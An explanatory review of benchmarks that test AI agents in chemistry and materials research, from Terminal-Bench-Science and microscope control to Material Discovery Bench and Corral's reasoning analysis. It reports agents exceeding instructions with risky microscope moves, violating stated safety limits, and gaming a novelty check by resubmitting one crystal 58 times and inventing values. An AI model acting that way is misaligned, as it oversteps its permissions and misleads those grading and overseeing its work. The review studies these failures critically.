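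Seven of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are in chemistry or materials: four in materials science, two in chemistry and one in chemical and process engineering. In one of the chemistry tasks, the agent has to extend RDKit's method for generating conformers, the shapes a molecule can take when its bonds rotate. The new code must produce shapes that satisfy constraints on distances, angles and torsions (twists around a bond), including the direction of each twist.

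That direction is one reason the task is difficult. In a chain of four atoms, twists of +60° and −60° put the first and last atoms equally far apart, so code that checks only distances would accept either shape, although just one meets the requirement. Some of the distances are also ambiguous, as generally happens when a measurement shows that two atoms are close but several pairs could have produced the signal. The agent has to write new research software for this task, whereas most tasks in SciSkillBench only require it to call existing functions.

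### From 30% to 68%

When the suite came out in August, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led with 30.0%, averaged over three runs per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had 22.4%. The call for contributions had set a target score of 10% to 20% at release, and reviewers rejected tasks that the strongest models already solved easily. Terminal-Bench lists Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models it used to set the difficulty. The initial scores therefore partly reflect the selection of tasks, as in SciAgentBench.

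Models released in September did far better on the same 70 tasks. The table combines the release scores with later ones from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page. The physical sciences column covers 17 tasks, six of them in chemistry or materials and the rest in physics and astronomy. The page has no separate score for chemistry and materials.

| Model and scaffold | Model released | All 70 tasks | Physical sciences | Cost of all runs |
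|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 3 September 2026 | 68.1% | 58.8% | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 22 September 2026 | 63.3% | 60.8% | $4,874 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 1 September 2026 | 40.0% | 37.3% | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24 July 2026 | 30.0% | 27.5% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 9 July 2026 | 22.4% | 23.5% | $4,220 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 10 September 2026 | 15.7% | 27.5% | $386 |
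| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 16 July 2026 | 7.1% | 11.8% | $1,520 |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 12 August 2026 | 7.1% | 5.9% | $3,340 |

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If OpenAI's score for the older model matches the leaderboard's, the new one scored about 77%.

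Part of the rise could come from the selection, because reviewers removed only tasks that were easy for the July models, but that is unlikely to explain an increase from 30% to 68%. Contributors also develop the tasks in public on GitHub, so some could have been in a later model's training data. FrontierChallenge's 203 private tasks would help detect such exposure, although they include the tasks that need graphics processors and so aren't directly comparable with the released ones.

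Models rank very differently on the two suites. Grok 4.6 passed slightly more FrontierChallenge tasks than Claude Opus 5 but scored less than a quarter as much as Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The gap may reflect the different scaffold Grok ran in on Terminal-Bench-Science, the different sciences the suites cover, or the way tasks were selected. Terminal-Bench-Science kept problems that strong models failed to solve, while many FrontierChallenge submissions came close to full marks but failed on the rest. A laboratory that chose its agent from one leaderboard alone could easily pick the worse agent for its own kind of work.

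The developers plan to retire tasks that agents solve reliably or that turn out to be unclear. Contributions to version 0.2 are due by 5 October 2026. The developers will adjust that version's difficulty to the strongest models of the time, so a drop in scores between versions won't mean that agents have become worse.

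## Laboratory benchmarks: instruments, robots and new materials

Terminal-Bench-Science uses a container to start every run from the same state. A laboratory can't be reset this way because experiments use up samples and instruments drift. *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that limited samples, limited instrument time and slow results make it hard to repeat physical experiments many times under matched conditions. Liu and colleagues explain that Crucible Bench avoids the problem by replacing experiments with robot simulators and measurements that chemists had already published.

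Benchmarks on real equipment are harder to rerun and compare, but they test things a simulator usually leaves out, such as a pipette that slowly loses accuracy. If the task is to find a new material, there is also no reference answer.

### AFMBench: operating a microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a very sharp tip across a surface. The tip sits on a thin, flexible beam called a cantilever, and its bending shows the height of the surface. The user has to choose a cantilever, set the imaging parameters, lower the tip gently and scan. A careless movement can ruin the tip or the sample.

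Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected such a microscope to a system called AILA. AILA's planner passes each request to one of two agents. The first agent looks up the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to control the instrument, and the second improves and analyses the images. AILA can try up to 20 times to repair code that fails.

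AFMBench, the accompanying benchmark, has 100 tasks. Fifty need only the documentation and control code, 14 need only image analysis, 10 need only a calculation, and the other 26 combine these. Mandal and colleagues describe the tasks as requiring the real instrument, but only 66 involve the agent that controls it. The other 34 appear to involve only image analysis or calculation.

GPT-4o had the highest success rate, 65%, and GPT-3.5 had 33%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these totals are out of date and less useful than the pattern across task types. GPT-4o succeeded on 88% of documentation tasks, 57% of calculations and 33% of analysis tasks, but only 23% of tasks that combined documentation with analysis. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 failed every task that combined different kinds of work.

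Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, although it had led earlier tests of materials knowledge. It failed in 52% of runs, and more than half of these failures came from giving the task to the wrong agent. AILA's design is partly responsible, because a single agent with all the tools can't make that mistake. The developers compared the two designs on ten of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 70% in AILA and 58% as a single agent, a difference of three or four runs out of 30, which is too small to show which design is better.

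#### Actions that nobody requested

In one task, GPT-4o was only supposed to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip, which was potentially risky. In another, it was supposed to capture an image and calculate the friction, but it added further steps. Other models behaved similarly. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents may act from memory instead of following instructions.

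Their error analysis counts working code that does more than was asked as a failure to follow instructions, even when the result is correct. Checking only the final answer would miss this. An unnecessary tip movement can ruin the tip, whereas an unnecessary calculation usually only wastes time.

The developers tried to reduce the danger by withholding the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and reserving those operations for trained people. They also barred AILA from installing software, and a user's request to install some failed. These restrictions wouldn't have prevented the cantilever incident, because controlling the tip is one of the general operations AILA is allowed to perform. Withholding documentation is also weaker than removing permission, since a model might still produce the right command without it. Mandal and colleagues considered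 requiring human approval for risky actions but decided against it because waiting would slow the laboratory down.

#### An image without a reference

One of AILA's demonstrations, separate from the 100 tasks, shows how to grade a measurement without knowing the right answer. The microscope scans each line forwards and then backwards, and both scans should give the same profile. Over 15 rounds of three images each, AILA adjusted three settings that control how closely the tip follows the surface. The similarity between the two scans, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.39 and 0.77 in the first round and later rose above 0.81.

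A check like this can detect a badly tuned instrument on any sample, but not an error that affects both scans equally. A blunt tip, for example, makes narrow grooves look shallower in both directions, so both scans would show the same wrong shape.

### AISLE: 4,079 experiments at two sites

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) extends physical testing to chemistry on automated equipment. The company 律动造物 started the project, and researchers at 13 laboratories took part. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the first round of tests used two automated sites and took 46,626 minutes, or about 11 minutes per experiment.

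An agent proposes an experiment, the equipment carries it out, and the agent uses the measurements to choose the next one. The tasks include matching a target colour, adjusting a pH-sensitive formulation, and estimating a compound's pKₐ from spectra recorded at different pH values. Each site has a digital copy in which an agent can test a plan before using real materials.

The score combines four abilities: getting close to a target within a limited number of experiments, obeying safety limits, coping with changes in the equipment, and interpreting spectra and images. Of the models that completed all four parts, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100, but no model led in every part.

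#### Forbidden colours

No model fully passed the safety tasks, including GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.5. In the colour-matching version, the organisers told the agents in advance which colour ranges counted as unsafe, but nearly every model entered one on its way to the target.

The colours weren't dangerous, so the result is evidence about whether an agent follows a restriction, not about how it would handle a toxic or explosive mixture. An agent also knows which colours are forbidden but has to learn from experiments which mixtures produce them, so some early violations may have been accidents. Testing a cautious search program with no language model on the same tasks would show how many violations were avoidable.

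Laboratories can also enforce limits in software instead of relying on the agent to follow them. 机器之心 describes one such system, VERID, which Google Research presented in October 2026. It keeps a digital record of the robot arms, liquid volumes and supplies, and checks planned operations before the equipment performs them.

#### A pipette that delivers too little

AISLE also tests how agents respond when the equipment changes, such as when a pipette gradually delivers less liquid than the agent requests. 机器之心 reports that the models adjusted later experiments to compensate, but rarely identified the equipment as the problem or asked for a recalibration.

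An agent that compensates for an inaccurate instrument can produce the right mixture but record the wrong recipe. In a hypothetical example, the best recipe needs 50 microlitres of dye, but the pipette delivers 10% less than requested. The agent learns by trial and error to request 55.6 microlitres, and the colour matches. Anyone who follows the recorded recipe with an accurate pipette will use 11% too much dye. A grader that only measures the colour would miss this error and give the agent full marks.

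### When the agent also has to handle the equipment

In AFMBench and AISLE, the agent sends commands and the equipment carries out the movements. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) compares this arrangement with one in which the agent has to control a robot's gripper itself. The comparison uses an acid titration and four physics experiments, such as finding the focal length of a lens.

Six agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek and Kimi, succeeded in 0% to 48% of runs when they had to handle the apparatus themselves. The same agents succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs when they had three tools that moved parts to a named place, pressed controls and slid parts along a rail. The remaining failures came from taking readings, for example from an out-of-focus image. Handling the apparatus was by far the greatest difficulty in these experiments, which are school exercises with well-known methods.

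An agent's performance in a laboratory depends heavily on what the machines can do by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats dexterity and integration as separate properties of a laboratory. A laboratory may be easy to connect to an agent but able to perform only a few operations, or it may have dexterous robots that are hard to connect.

### MatScope: an investigation revealed in stages

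A scientist also has to decide what each new measurement means for the rest of a project. MatScope, released in November 2026, tests this on metal alloys. In *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use "evolving" to mean that evidence accumulates. The agent works with written descriptions and published measurements, which the benchmark releases in stages, and nobody operates a laboratory during the test.

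MatScope has three parts. The first contains 200 tasks, which 11 models answered without tools. The second gives an agent 20 of the problems the models had failed, along with tools for literature search and calculation, but blocks access to the publications the questions came from. The third, MatEvoBench-20, follows 20 research projects. The model predicts all the requested measurements, receives the results one at a time, and revises its predictions for those still hidden.

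#### How the answers are fixed

The reference answers come from measurements in published studies, and each has its own scoring rule. Numerical answers are graded from 0 to 5 by how close they are to the measured value. In one fatigue problem, a metal sample survived 106,000 cycles of loading. An estimate of 100,000 scored 5, and one of 150,000 scored 3. At a lower stress, a sample survived 740,000 cycles, and an estimate of 3,000,000 scored 0.

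Grading each value separately matters because an average can look right when every answer is wrong. In one task, DeepSeek Pro predicted a temperature shift of −40 K for each of four alloys. The measured shifts were +61, +55, +36 and +5 K, so the prediction nearly matched their average size of 39 K but had the wrong sign for all four alloys.

Published measurements don't show how much a second sample would have differed. A model that predicts a strength within 3% of the published value may be as close as another laboratory would get by repeating the experiment. The scoring bands allow for some of this variation, but the reference answer still comes from one sample in one study.

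#### Calculation, prediction and revision

In the first part, the 11 models fully solved between 13.5% and 19.0% of the tasks. They earned 92% to 99% of the available credit on questions that supplied all the numbers for a calculation, but 23% to 31% when they had to predict a measurement from an alloy's composition and treatment.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the other two parts. The table shows the percentage of credit each model earned.

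| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected failures, without tools | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| The same questions, with literature and calculation tools | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 48 measurements, predicted before any results | 32.0 | 21.4 |
| The same 48, predicted just before each was revealed | 37.5 | 37.7 |

The tools helped very little, and some of the improvement may come from trying again, because the questions were chosen for their low scores and the models' answers varied considerably between identical attempts. Comparing the tool-using agents with a fresh attempt without tools would show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

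Agents sometimes found the right information but used it wrongly. One question asked how much an alloy's strength increased when it was aged, a heat treatment that hardens it. The strength rose from 299 to 386 megapascals, an increase of 29%. Fable 5.1 found the 386 but calculated the increase from 320, the starting value in a different comparison, which gives 21%.

Earlier results from the same project helped more, at least for Fable 5.1. Astra's gain of 5.5 points could be due to chance, but the results helped it greatly in one case, where it had to predict the density of dislocations (line-shaped defects in a crystal) in an aluminium alloy after stretching. Its first estimate was about an eighth of the measured value. After it saw the densities at smaller strains, its estimate was within 8% of the measured value.

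Astra's predictions also sometimes got worse as new results arrived. For another aluminium alloy, it successively predicted strengths of 445, 435, 430 and 445 megapascals, and the measured value was 431.3. Dong and colleagues treat this as a loss of accuracy, but the final error is only about 3%, so this is weak evidence of a reasoning failure. Across the 48 measurements, Astra's error fell for 16, rose for 9 and stayed the same for 23.

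### Material Discovery Bench: a task with no answer key

MatScope can grade a prediction because someone has already made and measured the alloy. The task in Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* is to propose materials that nobody has reported. Its stated purpose is to find better insulators for chips with stacked memory and logic, which are hard to cool. The layers between the memory and logic need a dielectric (an insulating material) that also conducts heat well.

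A candidate counts as a computational discovery if it is new and meets five conditions:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | More than 20 watts per metre per kelvin |
| Dielectric constant | Less than 10 |
| Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) | At least 20 gigapascals |
| Shear modulus (resistance to shearing) | At least 6 gigapascals |
| Dynamic stability | The structure holds together when its atoms vibrate |

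DFT calculations check the candidates. Diamond easily meets every numerical limit, so the challenge is to find a new material that does. The conditions don't require stability against decomposition. A structure can be stable under small vibrations and still have a higher energy than a mixture of other compounds, which often makes it difficult to produce.

The agent must therefore also propose a recipe for making a thin film of each material. Researchers in thin-film deposition wrote the rubrics for grading the recipes. A model judge applies the rubrics, and the same researchers reviewed and calibrated its grading.

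#### More than 500 materials and one plausible recipe

The table below shows the leaderboard as of August 2026. The last three columns count the recipes that received each verdict. Discovered Materials gives the full breakdown for four of the seven models.

| Model | New materials per run | Would not attempt | Could attempt, unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
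| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | 0 |

Together, the models found more than 500 materials that passed the computational checks. Only one, from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a recipe that the grader considered plausible. According to Discovered Materials, most of the worst recipes gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal structure, and some were dangerous to try.

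One success is almost no evidence of which model is best at synthesis. If Kimi K3 had produced plausible recipes at the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol, one in 80, it would have had a 58% chance of producing none in 43. The single success may also be a judging error, since a judge that wrongly approved one bad recipe in 500 would be expected to approve about one of the 510 in the table. The finding that the models do poorly overall is much more certain, because the judge would have to have wrongly rejected a very large number of recipes for the models to be competent.

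Making the material is the obvious test, and the company was attempting it in August. But a failed attempt wouldn't prove the material impossible to make, because a different temperature or starting compound might work.

#### Fifty-eight copies of one crystal

A task without stored answers needs rules for what counts as new, and agents found gaps in those rules. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times as larger and larger blocks of its crystal. Claude Opus 5 submitted one material ten times in the same way. The novelty check compared only the repeating units, so it treated each block as a different material, just as it would treat silicon's two-atom and eight-atom units. A program can catch such copies by reducing every structure to its smallest repeating unit before comparing them.

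In another run, Fable 5 submitted an invented thermal conductivity 15 times in a row. It had been told to submit only measured values and that the grader would recompute them, so the invented numbers were unlikely to help.

The agent also worked through a series of thin diamond sheets with hydrogen on their surfaces. Each extra layer of carbon changes the chemical formula, and the agent noted that "each distinct composition" would add another candidate with a good score. Unlike the enlarged blocks, these sheets are different materials, but benchmark designers who count discoveries still have to judge whether a five-layer sheet is a separate discovery from a four-layer one.

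Discovered Materials makes that decision itself. The company works on new materials for semiconductors and runs both the benchmark and the laboratory that tests the results. It has an interest in showing both that the search is promising and that synthesis needs expertise that the models lack. Its public release of the materials lets others repeat the calculations and check whether the materials are new. The recipe verdicts are harder to verify independently, because other experts would have to grade the recipes again or try them.

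### The A-Lab: made, but was it new?

Even a physical sample may not prove that an agent has discovered something. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, heats them, scans the products with X-rays and uses the results to plan further experiments. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days without human help. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The A-Lab researchers later corrected their paper.

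The paper's title, originally "An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials", also changed. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) lists both the paper and its correction with "inorganic" in place of "novel", which removes the claim that the materials were new.

Experts can disagree about this because X-ray diffraction doesn't always identify a material uniquely. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. An alloy of equal parts iron and cobalt, a textbook case and not an A-Lab compound, can be ordered, with the two metals in alternating positions, or disordered, with the metals placed at random. Order produces extra peaks. X-rays scatter from electrons, and iron has 26 and cobalt 27, so the height of an extra peak relative to a main one is roughly

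((27 − 26) / (27 + 26))² ≈ 0.0004.

A peak 0.04% as high as a main peak easily disappears in the noise. A standard DFT calculation assigns a particular atom to each position, so it usually predicts an ordered compound. A laboratory that tries to make that compound but gets a known, disordered one could see a good match and report a discovery.

More evidence can resolve some of these cases. For example, iron and cobalt scatter neutrons quite differently, so neutron measurements can reveal the order that X-rays miss. Novelty is harder to establish, because a compound's absence from a database doesn't prove that nobody has made it, and chemists may disagree on whether an ordered version of a known alloy is a new material.

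These checks take time, but Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A benchmark that rewarded agents for making new materials could therefore collect claims much faster than experts could examine them. Its designers would have to define in advance what counts as a different material and which measurements count as proof, then give the samples to a laboratory with no stake in the score.

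## Corral: grading how an agent reasons as well as what it answers

When there is no reference answer, as with a claimed new material, people have to judge a result partly by how the agent reached it. Corral is a benchmark framework for studying how agents reason in chemistry and materials research. It scores final answers, and its developers have also classified the steps of agents' written reasoning to see whether agents test their ideas and drop those the evidence contradicts.

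### From four environments to eight

Corral first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, with environments for molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The choice between two scaffolds made little difference to success, and the match between the available tools and the task mattered much more. The developers measured this match by embedding similarity, which represents texts as lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. When the match was poor, a scaffold that prompted the model to reason could not make up for it.

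In April 2026, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues published *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which expanded Corral to eight environments and more than 25,000 runs.

| Type of task | Environment | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Molecular simulation | Runs LAMMPS to find properties such as a melting point |
| Workflow | Surface construction | Cuts a surface from a crystal and places a molecule on it |
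| Workflow | Property prediction | Trains a model to predict the formation energies of materials |
| Workflow | Microscopy | Operates a real atomic force microscope and analyses the images |
| Planning | Synthesis planning | Finds a route to a molecule within limits on cost and steps |
| Inquiry | Structure from spectra | Works out an unknown molecule from its spectra |
| Inquiry | Ion identification | Finds which metal ions a simulated solution contains |
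| Inquiry | Circuit inference | Works out a hidden network of resistors from measurements |

In a workflow task, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure correctly. In an inquiry, it has to form a hypothesis, choose a test and revise the hypothesis if the result contradicts it. Suppose the agent adds chloride to an unknown solution and a white solid forms. The solution could contain silver, lead or mercury(I) ions. Ammonia dissolves silver chloride, blackens mercury(I) chloride and leaves lead chloride white. An agent that answers "silver" before adding ammonia could only be right by luck.

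Five of the environments have several levels. Ion identification starts with three to five candidate ions and goes up to 15 or more, and the sample is limited, so the agent can't try everything. In microscopy, the first level specifies every scan setting, while the last gives only the objective.

### What the agents scored

Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as tagged text. In structured tool calling, it makes the calls through the provider's interface. Each cell in the table gives the average score in per cent with ReAct, then with tool calling.

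| Environment and level | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface construction | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Property prediction | 73 / 100 | 73 / 53 | 0 / 80 |
| Microscopy, most guidance | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Microscopy, least guidance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 40 |
| Synthesis planning, simplest targets | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Synthesis planning, hardest targets | 38 / 38 | 18 / 12 | 0 / 3 |
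| Circuit inference | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Ion identification, fewest ions | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
| Ion identification, most ions | 28 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Structure from spectra, harder level | 39 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 7 |

Scores were generally lower on inquiries than on guided workflows, but the type of task doesn't fully determine its difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 solved most of the circuits but failed every run of the microscopy task with the least guidance. Each microscopy level has only one task, which each agent attempted five times, so the microscopy percentages are very rough.

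### Model against scaffold

To separate the possible causes, the team first gave the models multiple-choice questions about each environment, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated each model's ability θ with

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success on the tasks from these abilities, the environment and level, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions.

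Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, environment and level for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. In a second breakdown, which combines reasoning with knowledge, the language model's share is 45.2%. The analysis has no term for the match between tools and task, so it can't show whether that match still matters as much as the workshop paper found.

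The figure for the scaffold is misleadingly small. Averaged over all 17 levels, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 4% with ReAct and 32% with tool calling. GPT-4o scored 22% with ReAct and 20% with tool calling, so changing the scaffold reverses the ranking of these two models. Formatting errors probably explain much of this, because 41% of GPT-OSS's trajectories contained malformed output, such as missing tags in ReAct. The statistical model estimates a single scaffold effect for all language models, so it can't capture a scaffold that greatly lowers one model's score and barely affects the others.

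The shares also depend on what the team chose to compare. The language models differed greatly in ability, whereas both scaffolds were simple loops. The Corral website offers a planning scaffold and a reflection scaffold, but the paper reports no results for either. The SciSkillBench results with web search and debugging showed that a scaffold can matter a great deal when it gives the model new abilities.

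*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that two coding agents with the same model had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for two with the same scaffold and different models. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), however, the scaffold explained more of the variation in coding agents' behaviour than the model did in 44 of 63 comparisons. The model may therefore largely determine whether a coding agent succeeds, while the scaffold has more influence on how it goes about the task.

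### How a trajectory becomes a graph

Whereas FrontierChallenge's judges scored trajectories as a whole, Corral's analysis turns each one into a graph of labelled steps and the links between them. Ríos-García and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. They selected 626 trajectories from the ReAct runs, because only these contain explicit reasoning steps.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trajectory in overlapping windows of 20 messages, labelled the steps and supplied a quotation to support each label.
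3. In a second pass, it added links, such as "tests", "informs", "contradicts" and "updates to".
4. A program searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim or best guess that the agent could revise |
| Test | An action that seeks new scientific information |
| Evidence | Any result that a tool returns |
| Judgment | An interpretation that goes beyond repeating a result |
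| Commitment | Holding to an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support |

Revision is a link in this scheme, from an earlier hypothesis to a later one that replaces it.

One of Sonnet 4.5's trajectories shows how the labels work. The agent proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester (hypothesis) and simulated its spectrum (test). The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three (evidence). The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" (judgment). It then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway (commitment), so the graph contains a contradiction but no revision.

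#### Checking the labels

Two experts refined the instructions using 50 trajectories until both were satisfied with the labels. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 25. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items and with Sonnet 4.5 on 95.7%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the experts marked nearly every item as correct. Two reviewers who each approved 96% of the items at random would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa for such lopsided data, which gives 0.853. But it assumes that chance agreement would be 50%, so it only restates the 92.6% agreement rate on a different scale.

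The review also appears to cover only the labels and links that Sonnet 4.5 produced. It is good evidence that those were reasonable, but weak evidence about links that Sonnet missed, and several of the bad patterns consist of a missing link. Sonnet was instructed to omit any link it was unsure of. Because it worked in windows of 20 messages, it could also have missed the link between a result and the agent's much later use of it. Both would make agents' reasoning look worse than it was. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under test, so an independent labeller would have been preferable.

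Hand annotation gives some independent support. Two experts separately marked the steps of 773 trajectories from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, in both scaffolds. They recorded 1,465 cases in which an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, much like the loops in SciAgentBench.

### Ignored evidence and revised beliefs

| Pattern | Definition | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
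| Evidence non-uptake | The agent collects evidence and never uses it | 68% |
| Untested claim | The agent states a hypothesis with no link to a test | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence leads the agent to replace a hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | The agent checks one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

The 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, it is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that used 95% of its results would still leave at least one unused in

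1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

of trajectories with 22 results each. Longer trajectories give an agent more chances to trigger the pattern. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, had the highest rate of ignored evidence (81%), while GPT-OSS had the lowest (35%).

The definition of evidence is also very broad and includes every tool result, even confirmation that the agent has saved a file. Such messages may help explain why the rate was higher in workflow tasks (82%) than in inquiries (60%), although evidence matters more in an inquiry.

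Some of the ignored evidence was clearly important. In one spectroscopy task, Sonnet 4.5 retrieved 20 candidate structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, then simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which couldn't have been one of the candidates because its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂.

The revision figures need similar care. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to change it, but its trajectory still counts as a fixed belief. The published rates don't separate these cases from those in which the agent kept a wrong hypothesis.

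The models also differed more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis because of evidence in 41% of its trajectories, GPT-4o in 21% and GPT-OSS in 13%. These figures come from a table in the appendix, but the appendix text gives 4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o. The table is probably correct, because its figures average about 25%, close to the published total of 26%.

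### Replaying part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help an agent finish. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and collected successful and failed trajectories. They replayed either the first one or two steps of a trajectory, or all but the last one or two, and let a new run continue from there. The software executed the replayed tool calls again so that the environment matched that point in the trajectory.

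In property prediction, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate above normal. In ion identification and structure from spectra, early steps made almost no difference, and success rose sharply only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. Replaying most of a failed run reduced success in these two environments to 12% or less, compared with at least 40% in property prediction.

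This suggests that agents have trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning. In ion identification, though, a failed run may also have used up much of the limited sample, which would make recovery hard for anyone.

According to the abstract, the bad reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful trajectories. But the published results of this experiment are success rates, which rose, and they don't show whether the agents' reasoning patterns changed.

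### Whether the reasoning matters if the answer is right

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer doesn't justify trust if the agent ignored contrary evidence in reaching it, because nobody knows whether the same approach will work on the next problem. For example, when a sample contains silver, an answer key gives full marks to the agent that guesses "silver", although the same reasoning would fail on a sample containing lead.

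In experiments from the 2026 paper *Position*, coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agents reached results that looked right through incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed.

Grading the answers can also catch such agents. A set of samples containing silver, lead and mercury would expose the guesser through its wrong answers. Ríos-García and colleagues write that grading by outcome can't detect these failures, but their own outcome scores were low in exactly the environments that require hypothesis testing. The case for examining the process is much stronger in real research, where there may be one sample and no answer key.

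The paper doesn't compare success rates on the same task between trajectories with and without ignored evidence. That comparison would show how much the bad reasoning patterns matter in practice.

### Written reasoning, human routine and newer models

Corral's labels describe what an agent writes, which may differ from how the model reached its answer. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed social biases without mentioning them in their written reasoning. An agent could likewise use a result without mentioning it, and Corral would count the result as ignored. An agent could also mention a result without using it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a reasoning model to someone who, on the phone with a fitness trainer, makes noises of effort without doing the exercises.

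As a remedy, Ríos-García and colleagues propose training models on the quality of their reasoning. But a model rewarded for Corral's patterns might learn to write down hypotheses and revisions that have no effect on its answer.

There is also no human baseline. Chemists often follow a routine without stating a hypothesis or designing a separate test for each inference. In one published example of an untested claim, Sonnet 4.5 read a hydrogen spectrum, inferred that the molecule contained certain groups, then requested a mass spectrum. Many chemists would do the same, and the molecule's mass would help check the inference. Labelling the records of chemists working on the same tasks would show which patterns are specific to agents. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports one difference from human scientists. No model spontaneously proposed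 that an effect was absent, which people did more freely. But that study concerned research ideas, not the interpretation of experiments.

Newer models may well do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models that could run code came close to the correct probabilities, even in invented problems about classifying proteins. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the experiment's first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. Neither study used Corral's tasks, and no Corral results for the newest models appear to be available.

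Scaffolds may be able to change these habits too. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work never explicitly updated a belief. When a protocol required it to record hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, it completed the whole cycle. This is evidence against the claim by Ríos-García and colleagues that scaffolds alone can't fix the problem, although recording a revised belief doesn't guarantee a better answer.

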